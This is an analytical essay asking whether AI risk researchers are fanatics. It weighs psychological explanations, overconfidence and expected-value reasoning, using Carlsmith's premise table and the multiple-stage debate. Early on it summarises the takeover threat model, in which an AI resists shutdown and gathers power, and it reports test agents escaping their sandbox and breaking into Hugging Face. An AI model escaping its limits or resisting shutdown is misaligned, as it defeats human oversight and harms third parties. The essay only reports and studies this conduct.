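# Are AI Risk Researchers Fanatics? Psychological Motives, Overconfidence and Acting on Small Probabilities

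## What critics mean by calling AI risk researchers fanatical

AI risk researchers study the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will kill everyone or otherwise ruin humanity's future. Since the 2000s critics have called them fanatics, cultists and prophets of doom. Defenders reply that an odd belief may be true even if odd people hold it. For most of that time the dispute stayed within internet forums, philosophy departments and a few technology companies, but in September 2026 it became a national political argument in the United States.

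On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large amount of text. In a post on X, which CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Superintelligence means AI that can outthink the most capable people. His most widely shared claim was that the developers themselves sincerely think AI "could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

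Coxon was describing what his colleagues believe, and he gave no number. Samuel Marks, who works on AI oversight at Anthropic, supported the description in a personal capacity, LBC reported in *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon also told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He fears a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

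The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. (Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals reliably match what people want.) Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" above 10%, and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The Journal noted in *Researcher quits leading AI company over fears technology could ‘kill us all’* that Hubinger, like Coxon, called the risk from present models low. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that the estimate was "not unreasonable".

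In an interview that Fox News posted on 16 September, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, described effective altruism as "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult". Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good, and Sankar called it the dominant culture of the AI laboratories. Townhall (2026), a conservative outlet, reprinted the quotation with approval. President Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax, as the Indian newspaper The Free Press Journal reported in *'Attempted Coup'*.

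### Who the researchers are and what they believe

The movement Sankar attacks is older than the technology. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, initially to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. Within a few years he decided that such a system would probably be lethal unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky's essays and the forum LessWrong, which he started in 2009, brought together the rationalists, a community that tries to correct its own biases and reason more clearly. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a bestseller whose title is its thesis: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

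Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, gave the worry an academic form when he introduced the concept of existential risk in a 2002 paper. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the case about AI to general readers. Effective altruism took shape around 2010, with global poverty as its best-known cause. Many of its members came to rank AI among the most pressing problems, and its donors became a main source of funding for work on AI risk. The three circles overlap heavily. Coxon spent formative years in London's rationalist scene, according to a Wall Street Journal profile that Talking Points Memo discusses in *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*.

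Sankar is therefore right that the fear came before the machines. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, makes the same point about Coxon in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), calling him a "long-time AGI doomer" who was already convinced when he joined the laboratories. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) If so, Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence than it first appeared, because his fear didn't start with what he saw there. It is still some evidence, since three years inside two laboratories could have reassured him and evidently did not.

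Most of these people accept a short argument. Companies are trying to build AI systems more capable than people at the things that confer power, such as research, engineering, planning and persuasion, and they may succeed. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system pursues the goals its makers intended. Developers shape a model largely by rewarding good behaviour in training, and a model could behave well in training for many different underlying reasons. A system with some other goal would have reason to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off, because both help with almost any goal. If it were also more capable than the people trying to stop it, they could lose control of it for good. The system would not need to bear people any malice. Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*, mentions the stock illustration of a "paperclip maximizer" that turns the universe, including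 people, into paperclips.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test got out of their supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Singal sees this as a small instance of what the doomers describe, because the agents pursued their task single-mindedly and broke the law on the way. Sankar, in an interview of 11 October that CBS News published as *Transcript* (2026), called it a defective product. He said OpenAI left the agents with internet access, asked them to do well on a benchmark and set no limits on how. In both accounts, the agents found a route that their operators had neither wanted nor blocked. The two sides disagree about whether ordinary engineering will close such routes when the systems are far more capable.

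Two terms recur in the dispute. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. This includes outcomes in which people survive, such as billions living indefinitely under machines that allow them no say in anything. P(doom) is an informal term for the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

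Speakers who give a p(doom) differ on what counts as doom, by what date, and whether the figure assumes that someone builds superintelligence, yet people quote the figures as though they all measured the same thing. Hubinger's statement is unusually definite, since it refers to the death of all humans within ten years. His probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at any time must be at least as high, because it includes that case. Even so, Sankar credited the 10% to Coxon, and The Free Press Journal, in a passage that evidently refers to Hubinger, gave it as the chance of "catastrophic harm", a far wider category. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers not to give a number. In an interview broadcast in CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 13, 2026* (2026), he said that the probability of something bad is very low if companies build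 AI in the right way and very high if they do not. A single p(doom) averages over those two futures, so it includes a guess about how people will behave as well as one about machines.

### Three charges in one word

A critic who calls these researchers fanatical may be making any of three accusations, and each calls for different evidence.

In everyday speech, a fanatic is someone who is rigidly certain, can't tolerate doubt, and has an identity that depends on a cause. Critics who call AI researchers a "doomsday cult" are making this accusation, as is Sankar when he suggests that they have filled a "god-shaped hole". The relevant evidence is how the researchers treat people who disagree and what they do when events go against them. The accusation also assumes that the researchers are sincere, which is hard to reconcile with another popular complaint, that talk of doom is advertising. Sankar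 made both complaints in an earlier interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, which La Razón summarised in *Shyam Sankar, CTO de Palantir, dice que el pánico por la IA*. He blamed a spiritual void in Silicon Valley and also called pessimism a strategy for raising money. Some people in the industry may be believers and others salesmen, but a critic has to say which he means. Goertzel, who is hostile to the publicity around Coxon, grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

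Overconfidence means holding probabilities more extreme than one's evidence or track record supports. Sankar turns to this charge when he says that the prophecies have "no rooting in a technical reality" and that the doomsayers' forecasts have failed. Whether the charge is right doesn't depend on how open-minded the researchers are. Critics can also make it without insulting anyone. The *Position Paper* from AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making, objects to "analytic weaknesses" in a debate that gives superintelligence so much attention, while affirming that long-term risks deserve consideration. People who dismiss the danger can be overconfident too. Calling it a hoax puts its probability near zero, which needs support just as a probability near one does.

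The last accusation is about how to act once the numbers are in, and it depends on the idea of expected value: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a health ministry has two plans. Under one, five people will certainly die. Under the other there is a 1% chance that 1,000 people die and a 99% chance that nobody does. The expected loss of the risky plan is

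0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10 lives,

against 5 for the safe one. A ministry that goes by expected value accepts the five deaths, although 99 times in 100 the gamble would have cost nothing. The two plans break even at a probability of 0.5%, so the decision also rests on the 1% being roughly right.

Many people find that reasoning reasonable, but it applies however small the probability is. A one-in-a-million chance of losing ten million lives also comes to an expected loss of ten, and so does a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing ten trillion future lives. If there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, maximizing expected value leads to what decision theorists call fanaticism, the view that a chance of a large enough good is better than any sure good, however tiny that chance is. The best-known illustration is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger gets money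 from someone by promising an enormous payoff. "Fanaticism" is not an insult in this technical sense, and some philosophers defend the view under that name.

Any one of the three charges can be true of a person when the other two are false. Suppose Ruth campaigns against AI development and puts the chance of catastrophe at 8%, a figure she copied from a careful forecaster and which is exactly what the evidence supports. She has never re-examined it and never will. She has dropped the friends who questioned it, and without the campaign she would not know what to do with her life. Her character is fanatical, but her estimate is sound, and she would refuse to spend a penny on a one-in-a-billion danger.

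Colin, an engineer whose only fault is overconfidence, thinks there is a 95% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2035. He bases this on two books and a podcast. He is cheerful about it and likes hearing the other side. When he loses a bet, he pays and lowers his estimate, but by far too little. Like most people, he ignores risks below one in a thousand.

Leila is an actuary who thinks that AI will almost certainly turn out fine. She puts the chance of extinction at one in fifty million, revises that estimate when she learns more, and enjoys the company of people who think even that is silly. Yet she gives her savings to AI safety rather than to a clinic that would certainly save several lives, because she multiplies her tiny probability by all the people who might ever live. She would do the same at half the probability if the number of possible future people were large enough to compensate.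 Although she is the one nobody would call a fanatic in ordinary conversation, she is the only one of the three who is fanatical about small probabilities.

Some replies to the critics address only one of these accusations. Singal, who discloses that he gives to effective altruist causes, argues that the polyamory and general oddness of the rationalist scene are no reason to discount its claims. This fairly answers attacks on the rationalists' character, but not the question of whether Hubinger's 10% should be 1%. On the critics' side, a Talking Points Memo columnist finds the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions) absurd, and says their prominence among AI doomers gives him pause. But he concedes that the movement's absurdity does not show that AI is safe.

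Some complaints fall outside all three. Philip Ball writes in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the real objection concerns "the framing" and not the probabilities, because the AI industry has set the terms on which everyone else discusses AI. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026) compares effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and a right to make others comply. Both objections depend on a group's power, not on whether it is fanatical, so they would apply even to a modest, well-calibrated group that had acquired too much influence.

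### Taking ideas seriously

The three charges are easy to confuse because of a disposition called taking ideas seriously. It means working out what follows from a belief and acting on it, even when the result is strange or demanding. Most people do this only occasionally. For example, they agree that a stranger's child matters as much as a neighbour's, but give nothing to the stranger. Effective altruists made it their programme to act on such beliefs, and Sankar's essay lists some of the results, including concern for the welfare of shrimp.

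A person who gives up money or a career because of an argument looks much like a fanatic to an onlooker. According to the account Goertzel retells, Coxon left two months before his equity vested. Conviction differs from fanatical character in whether the person would change course if the argument failed, and an onlooker can't tell that from a resignation. A disposition to act on arguments also makes overconfidence more damaging. If someone says 90% when the evidence supports 9%, the mistake has worse consequences when they rearrange a life or an institution around the figure than when they carry on as before. And someone who accepts that expected value should govern choice, and follows that idea through without stopping, ends up making Leila's donation.

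People who agree about the danger can still act differently. Coxon complained that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" the stakes. He said people at Anthropic do understand the danger but keep building because they expect nobody else to act responsibly. He left and called for a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. Hubinger, who agrees with him about the danger, stayed and said that the company is trying its best.

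## The claim that fear of AI catastrophe meets a psychological need

When Sankar says that AI researchers have filled a "god-shaped hole", he is insulting them, but he is also suggesting that people believe in the catastrophe because the belief meets a psychological need. The best-known version of this idea comes from Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer. He presented it in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016 and published the text on his site, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016), subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) retold the talk in June.

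In part of his talk, Cegłowski takes what he calls the inside view and disputes the case for dangerous superintelligence on its merits. He doubts, for instance, that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could keep increasing. He also takes the outside view, which means judging an argument by the people who make it instead of by its content. In his example, strangers in robes knock on a door and announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour the householder can't fault their reasoning, but he should still notice their robes, their remote compound and their speaking in unison, and conclude that they belong to a cult. Cegłowski recommends the same caution to anyone who finds the arguments about AI persuasive.

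*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (Gray 2017), written for MIRI, addresses the inside arguments in detail. The outside arguments need a different kind of answer because they are claims about people's psychology.

### How the mechanism is supposed to work

Cegłowski never sets out his explanation in order, but his remarks fit together. A clever twenty-year-old programmer who grew up without religion, for example, might want his life to matter and be afraid of dying. He reads that a machine will soon either destroy humanity or make it immortal, and that a few people with his skills may decide which. The argument offers him both an important role and a chance to escape death. Thousands of others read it and soon forget it, but people who share his desires stay, so the community fills up with people like him.

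Once the programmer has joined, he gains standing by showing conviction. Cegłowski says that enthusiasts give more credit to more outlandish ideas, because holding them shows the courage to follow a train of thought to its end. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, describes something similar in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in his newsletter, The Batch. He has seen people begin with mild warnings, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist. They then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they said in public. By this time the programmer works for a safety organisation, and so do most of his friends. If he came to doubt the danger, he could lose his job, his friends and his sense of who he is.

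Nobody has to lie for this to happen, which makes it a stronger charge than the complaint that doom is advertising. Every step in it is also ordinary. Political parties and doctoral programmes attract people who want what they offer, reward the keen ones and make it expensive to leave. A critic who wants to explain this particular belief therefore has to name a need that fear of AI meets better than its rivals do. Critics have named several, and the evidence for them differs a good deal. (Whether a proven need would count against the belief is a separate question.)

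### An epic mission

Cegłowski says one attraction of the idea is grandiosity, which he attributes to the huge numbers involved. In his book on superintelligence, Bostrom asks readers to picture all the happiness of one life as a single teardrop of joy. He says that if humanity spreads through the galaxy, those tears could fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. Malaria and war look trivial next to that total, and Cegłowski complains that anyone who accepts it cannot rationally work on another problem. He remembers similar reasoning under communism, when the promise of a perfected world excused the lack of everyday comforts. He also dislikes the story's appeal to readers as lone heroes who save the universe through technology and clever thinking, which he says has produced an industry full of rich men who think they are Batman.

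Ng points to people who profit from being seen as heroes. A company can "play savior" by warning that its competitors' AI is dangerous and its own is safe. Founders can impress investors, because a technology able to destroy the world sounds very valuable, and large firms can press governments for rules that burden open-source rivals. These motives for saying that AI is dangerous would apply equally to someone who didn't believe it. Ng grants that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and he prefers to argue about policies on their merits. He also declares his own commitment to open source.

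Better evidence for the epic mission comes from inside the movement. Valentine, who writes under that single name, co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops for rationalists. In a 2022 LessWrong post called "Here's the exit", he recalled that the work was thrilling when he was most afraid of AI. Everything felt epic, and even how the workshops dealt with their rubbish seemed to affect whether humanity would survive the coming decades. At other times he collapsed into despair, and he came close to suicide.

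Valentine noticed that the thrill depends on the situation seeming barely solvable, with frequent setbacks. If he is right, a hunger for heroism should pull people towards a middling p(doom), high enough to matter and low enough that heroic effort could help. Yudkowsky may still fit this pattern, despite his extreme estimate. Sigal Samuel reports in her Vox essay *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* (2025) that he puts the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone at 99.5% and regards even the best-intentioned safety research with despair. But he also thinks people could still refuse to build superintelligence, which leaves him a political mission.

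A bigger problem for the critics is that people can find an epic mission in AI without fearing it. Engineers who expect their models to cure every disease get the same sense of destiny, and they are often better paid. The wish to matter may explain why a gifted programmer works on AI rather than payroll software, but it does much less to explain why he thinks AI will kill him.

### A refuge from nihilism and death

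Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned science writer, puts more weight on mortality. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he treats Silicon Valley's hopes for superintelligence, space settlement and endless life as a single ideology of technological salvation. He argues that it appeals to people partly because it promises transcendence, an escape from death and every other human limit. Cegłowski had already counted four ways believers expect superintelligence to make them immortal. It might keep their bodies young, scan their brains into a computer, or reconstruct them after death from old recordings and other people's memories. If this world is already a simulation, whoever runs it may also have kept backups of them.

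David Chapman describes a related attraction in *Meaningness*, his online book about how people find and lose meaning. He uses "mission" for the stance that only higher purposes count, not everyday ones. This stance could appeal to someone who has lost a religion and fears that nothing matters, since few purposes are higher than protecting the future of all intelligent life. Yet Chapman has written a book-length warning about AI, so he evidently doesn't think every fear of it comes from a psychological need.

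Three of Cegłowski's four routes to immortality require a friendly superintelligence, and the fourth depends on the goodwill of whoever runs the simulation. The researchers being criticised expect an unfriendly superintelligence that would kill them and everyone they love, perhaps within years. It would be strange to seek refuge from death in that belief. A critic can answer that the hope and the danger belong to the same belief, and that believers accept the danger for the sake of the prize. This answer has some support, since Yudkowsky told Samuel that he still thinks superintelligence is desirable in principle and that humanity has no other bet for eventually colonising the galaxies. But he began with the hopeful version and gave it up for the frightening one. The need for a refuge explains the early enthusiasm for superintelligence much better than it explains the later fear.

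People rarely describe coming to believe in AI catastrophe as comforting. One reply to Valentine's post quoted someone who had talked with hundreds of people as they came to take such scenarios seriously, and who guessed that the experience was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some of them could no longer enjoy a day at the beach. Others agonised over whether they could still buy a hot cocoa when the money could go to something important. These people had gained a purpose but no longer felt allowed to care about anything smaller, which is very close to Chapman's mission stance.

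Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes the risk from AI seriously, offers a more sympathetic account of the connection between unbelief and fear. He describes an outlook he calls "deep atheism", a fundamental mistrust of nature and of intelligence by itself. A person with this outlook looks at a bear cub killed by an adult bear, or at a child dying of disease, and concludes that nobody is in charge who would prevent such things. Such a person will not expect a powerful new mind to be kind just because it is clever. For Carlsmith, the absence of God is a premise in the argument, since it removes one reason to expect things to turn out well. This also suggests that the wish for comfort can lead people to dismiss the risk, because those who trust in providence or progress would have to give up something precious to think that humanity might simply end.

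### The shape of a religion

Scholars of religion noticed a resemblance between ideas about AI and religious apocalypticism before most people had heard of AI risk. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci found the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in popular books by roboticists and futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. In both, a perfected world replaces a corrupt one and its inhabitants receive new bodies, which in the modern version are machines into which they upload their minds. The anthropologist Beth Singler later did fieldwork among transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limits through technology, and among people preoccupied with superintelligence. In a 2019 article, she described both existential hope and existential despair.

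Cegłowski draws a psychological claim from the resemblance to religion. He says committed atheists can enjoy the comforts of faith by imagining that people will build something with God's powers. In the believers' account, the machine will know everything and be able to do anything, and it will be benevolent if the programmers get it right and a devil if they don't. They also hold that there is no time to lose and that the cause needs money. Because the arguments appeal to religious instincts, he says, they are "hard to uproot" once they take hold.

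The comparison with religious apocalypses fits Moravec and Kurzweil, whom Geraci studied, better than it fits Yudkowsky and Soares. Moravec and Kurzweil looked forward to the transformation. The older apocalypses also offered believers something to look forward to, because the faithful would be saved, and this was much of their appeal. In the catastrophe that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts, believers die along with everyone else. Without the promise of salvation, the remaining similarity is that a small group issues an urgent warning and asks for funds, which is also true of the physicists who campaigned against nuclear weapons after 1945.

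The most damaging part of the comparison concerns evidence. Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", meaning that it was fun to think about but impossible to test with the technology of the day. This was largely fair in 2016. Researchers can now experiment on capable systems, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone planning it. Such evidence bears only indirectly on superintelligence, which does not yet exist. But the same events can now surprise both believers and sceptics, which was hardly possible when everyone was reasoning from first principles.

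Samuel also calls what the doomers hold a worldview, which is a more useful term. She found that she could not keep both their story and its rival, in which AI is a normal technology like electricity, in view at once. Each convinced her until she turned to the other, as with the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. She concluded that both were worldviews, made up of basic assumptions, values, and ways of reading evidence and making predictions. Because these parts support one another, a faulty one is hard to spot from outside, so she advises readers to check each part separately. The headline accuses only the doomers of selling a worldview, but by her own account the people who expect normality have one too, so having a worldview can't be what makes the doomers religious.

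### A displaced fear

Valentine believes that many people who dread AI are really afraid of something else. In his account, thinking hard about AI distracts them from an old pain they can't bear to feel. It does nothing about the cause, so the pain comes back and they think harder. He compares this to alcoholism. The body's fight-or-flight response supplies the energy, so the danger feels both terrifying and exciting. His test is whether someone's heart pounds over a danger that is years away. He argues that the response exists for threats a person can act on within minutes, so in that case it must be reacting to something other than the person's actual surroundings. His remedy is to stop strategising and attend to the feeling, a little at a time.

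He insists that AI risk may be real, and that his subject is what the fear does inside people. Several readers recognised themselves in his description, though one of them added that AI might still kill everyone. Others said they experienced nothing like this, yet they too expected a catastrophe. One reader challenged the test with the case of a prisoner who will die of thirst in a few days unless he finds the five-digit code to his door. At one attempt per second, trying every code takes nearly 28 hours. He has good reason to hurry, although no particular minute decides whether he lives. The reply was that hurrying is different from panicking, and that panic would make him worse at working through the codes. That answer preserves the advice, but it also means accepting that a slow danger can deserve urgent work.

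A worse problem with Valentine's theory is that he treats objections to it as further symptoms. If a reader asks what should be done about the real danger, Valentine replies that the need to ask comes from the addiction. He could answer any objection this way, so his having an answer is no evidence that the theory is true. One critic observed that the same diagnosis would fit a fan of the Boston Red Sox.

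A more modest version of the claim, that some people displace other fears onto AI, is easier to believe. One of the readers knew two people whose anxiety had fastened on the environment. Another reader had dreaded nuclear war in his youth and eventually decided that he was really afraid of his own death. This kind of fear seems to attach to whatever catastrophe is available. *Varieties of doom*, an essay from the same circles, similarly observes that AI "doom" covers many outcomes, some milder than death and some worse, and that people often react to all of them as strongly as they fear death. Displaced fear could explain why some people lose sleep over AI or readily see the end in every new model, but not why people without this anxiety also think AI is dangerous.

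A later LessWrong post, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, suggests a way to test whether the dread responds to events. Its author borrows a friend's comparison between the way people talk about the threat and a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise for ever but actually loops. The author suspects that if life in 2028 is basically like today, people will say that their dates were slightly off and that superintelligence is still just around the corner, and suggests that this would be a good time to reassess. The test works only if the world does stay much the same, because if it doesn't, anybody could be expected to grow more alarmed.

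### What makes a character fanatical

None of these needs makes a person a fanatic. Plenty of tolerant people have a mission, and nearly everyone fears death. Philosophers who write about fanatical character focus more on how someone holds a conviction and what would happen to them without it.

In section 347 of *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche wrote that fanaticism is the only strength of will that weak and insecure people can attain. He thought they need a single point of view to take over their senses and intellect because they could not hold themselves together otherwise. Katsafanas, in *How Nietzsche’s insights can help fight fanaticism*, calls the resulting certainty "needy". A secure person may be just as certain and just as unwilling to change his mind, but he can bear to hear objections.

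In *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*, Katsafanas (2019) develops this idea into a precise account of fanaticism. Enlightenment philosophers such as Locke and Kant had defined the fanatic by three faults of reason: he is unwavering in his ideal, won't examine it critically, and claims some authority for it beyond reason. Katsafanas objects that this definition also fits Pope Francis, who preached toleration and condemned violence. He calls such a person a "true believer" and asks what would turn a true believer into a fanatic.

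His answer has four parts. The fanatic has a sacred value, which he refuses to trade off or even weigh against anything else. He needs to treat it as sacred to preserve his sense of who he is. He feels that the value is in danger when other people don't share it. And he identifies with a group whose members define it by their devotion to that value. When all four are strong, dissent threatens the fanatic's value, group and self together, and violence becomes likely. *Fear, fanaticism, and fragile identities* (2023) adds that the fanatic can turn his hostility on outsiders, on wavering members of his own group, and on himself.

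Katsafanas's clearest example is Charles Freeman, a Massachusetts farmer who killed his young daughter in the 1870s because he believed that God required it. He assured his neighbours that she would rise on the third day. When she didn't, he stayed calm and explained that scripture uses the word "day" in a special sense. He reasoned quite cleverly about everything surrounding the one belief he could not give up.

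### Whether the researchers fit

Rigid certainty, the most familiar sign, is fairly easy to check because these people publish numbers. Samuel reports that Soares puts the chance of death by superintelligence "above 95 percent" and objects even to the word "risk", as one would in a car heading for a cliff. Yudkowsky's 99.5% means odds of 199 to 1, while Hubinger's "above 10%" means odds of at least 1 to 9. If Hubinger meant a figure near 10%, Yudkowsky's odds are about 1,800 times his. The comparison is rough because Hubinger was talking about the next ten years and Yudkowsky about what happens if someone builds superintelligence. Still, people who share a creed don't usually disagree this much. The critics have a case against Soares and Yudkowsky, the two men at MIRI, who may or may not have good grounds for their certainty, but very little case against Hubinger, since his estimate is in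 effect an admission that he doesn't know.

Human survival seems an obvious candidate for a sacred value, but for Katsafanas a person can value life immensely without holding it sacred. His example is the philosopher Peter Singer, one of the main inspirations of effective altruism, who will weigh a life against other goods, where the Catholic Church refuses. Effective altruists routinely do such weighing, and anyone who calculates expected values has to let his priorities change when the probabilities do. But if the stakes are large enough, no realistic change in the probabilities will alter the result, and survival then outweighs everything else just as a sacred value would. One reader told Valentine that he would rather go insane than slightly increase existential risk, which doesn't sound as if he was weighing survival against other goods.

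It is much harder to tell from outside whether anyone's self is fragile. Yudkowsky publicly reversed his view of superintelligence, which Freeman could never have done with his revelation. But Yudkowsky kept his vocation, which arguably became more heroic. The most direct evidence is again what people say about themselves. In the discussion of Valentine's post, a reader admitted that he had been afraid to stop brooding about AI because his sense of social security depended on being the sort of person who did. Another said that he would much rather build new things than prevent disasters, and was disappointed that reality didn't match his taste. Both needy certainty and its opposite evidently exist in this community, but we can't infer how common either is from the people who chose to comment.

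The charge of fanaticism is weakest on the fragility condition, which requires a person to feel that a value is diminished when others reject it. Katsafanas illustrates the condition with two examples. Genevieve wants others to care about the environment because she can't preserve it alone. Arthur opposes same-sex marriage because he feels that it makes traditional marriages less sacred, although he doesn't expect it to reduce their number. Only Arthur meets the condition. MIRI's leaders want everyone to accept a ban, which can look like a fanatic's intolerance of dissent, but campaigners against superintelligence are in Genevieve's position. They don't think human life loses any of its worth when Sankar laughs at them. They need others' cooperation even more than Genevieve does, because they believe that a single company that carries on developing superintelligence is enough to kill everybody.

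Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the building of superintelligence, by bombing data centres if necessary. That is an extreme proposal, and it would be a terrible one if they are wrong about the danger. But Katsafanas points out in *Group Fanaticism and Narratives of Ressentiment* that the Allies in the Second World War also promoted violence and were not fanatics for doing so. Readiness for violence is fanatical only if it comes from the four traits. A demand that states enforce a ban could come from those traits, or simply from the belief that the alternative is extinction. Such a demand also differs from private violence, which prosecutors have accused members of one rationalist splinter group of committing.

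Critics can document group identity more easily than the other traits. Rationalists have their own forum, vocabulary and canon, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu say in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that the AI safety community has a central figure, Yudkowsky, but no central argument. The three are hardly neutral. They run a company, Mechanize, and say their critics expect its work to destroy the world. Yudkowsky also does not command obedience, since many people who took up his ideas went to work at the laboratories he wants to close. Hinton shares the fear without belonging to the group.

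Many groups have a shared identity, so having one is weak evidence that a group is fanatical. Katsafanas imagines a knitting club whose members are all neo-Nazis but talk only about knitting. The members are fanatics, but the club is not a fanatical group because nothing about it makes them fanatics. A fanatical group has features that promote fanaticism in the people who join, most often a story in which hated outsiders are to blame for all their troubles. In the usual story about AI, the trouble comes from competition and an unsolved technical problem, and the people at fault are often friends or former colleagues. There are also less healthy signs. One reader of Valentine's post described friends who competed over who was more worried, as proof of who was cleverer, until their claims became absurd. But he wrote this on LessWrong, under a post in which Valentine accused the site's users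 of playing a game with their fear, and those users had voted the post up.

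## The claim that the reasoning is overconfident

The charge of overconfidence concerns only whether people who fear AI have enough evidence for their probabilities, whatever their motives. Critics point to the length of the argument, its numbers and the history of similar warnings. They direct the charge most of all at Yudkowsky and Soares, who are close to certain.

### Long chains of assumptions

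The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made a much-quoted version of this complaint in a 2023 exchange with the writer Richard Hanania. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted part of it in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* and said his own view was not far from Pinker's. According to Pinker, people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another" until they are well beyond anything experience supports. He thinks each added assumption compounds their ignorance. He also accuses them of ignoring the countless unforeseeable nuisances that hinder real-world plans.

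The arithmetic is on his side. Suppose a conclusion needs ten things to be true, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it. The conclusion then has a probability of

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

and if each step has only an 80% chance, the figure drops to 0.11. Someone who agrees at every step that the claim is probably true can finish by believing something that is probably false.

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who wrote about deep atheism, did this multiplication on his own argument while working at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the case for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true.

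| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands what power would do for it | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building a version that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
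| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth premises lower the total most. If Carlsmith had been certain of both, it would have been 32%. He doubted the third partly because he expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous tendencies, and because companies would have reasons not to release a system they didn't trust. He doubted the fifth because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of humans losing control. People might recall products, pass laws or ban whole classes of system once things began to go wrong. Pinker says such arguments leave out nuisances of this kind.

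He didn't put much trust in the 5%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. Small changes to the premises are enough to double the estimate, and few people could say whether their confidence in the third premise was 40% or 46%. If the two 40% figures become 46%, the two 65% figures become 74% and the 80% becomes 91%, the product is 10%.

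Yudkowsky thinks that estimating an outcome's chance by multiplying the probabilities of its stages is misleading. His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, which made his overall chance about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky discussed the forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

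Yudkowsky thinks the most common error is failing to update from one stage to the next. A forecaster who imagines Trump winning the first four stages should imagine a stronger candidate than anyone had expected, and raise the odds for the fifth. If two stages each look 50% likely, but anyone who passes the first has a 90% chance of passing the second, the chance of passing both is 45%, not 25%. People also forget that there may be a way round a stage. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so a motivated sceptic can make anything look unlikely by adding stages. Twenty stages at a cautious 90% each give a combined probability of 12%.

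Readers pointed out that multiplying conditional probabilities is correct mathematics, and that calling it a fallacy lets a critic avoid finding an actual mistake. One recalled that the best forecasters in a large forecasting project routinely broke questions down this way. Yudkowsky had singled out Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of the odds for cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, as an especially bad case. Kaufman responded in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and one reader who compared the two found none of the alleged errors obvious. Another thought Yudkowsky had a point about updating. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the most likely reason might be that cryonics had become a big, successful industry, in which case the later steps would also seem more likely to succeed.

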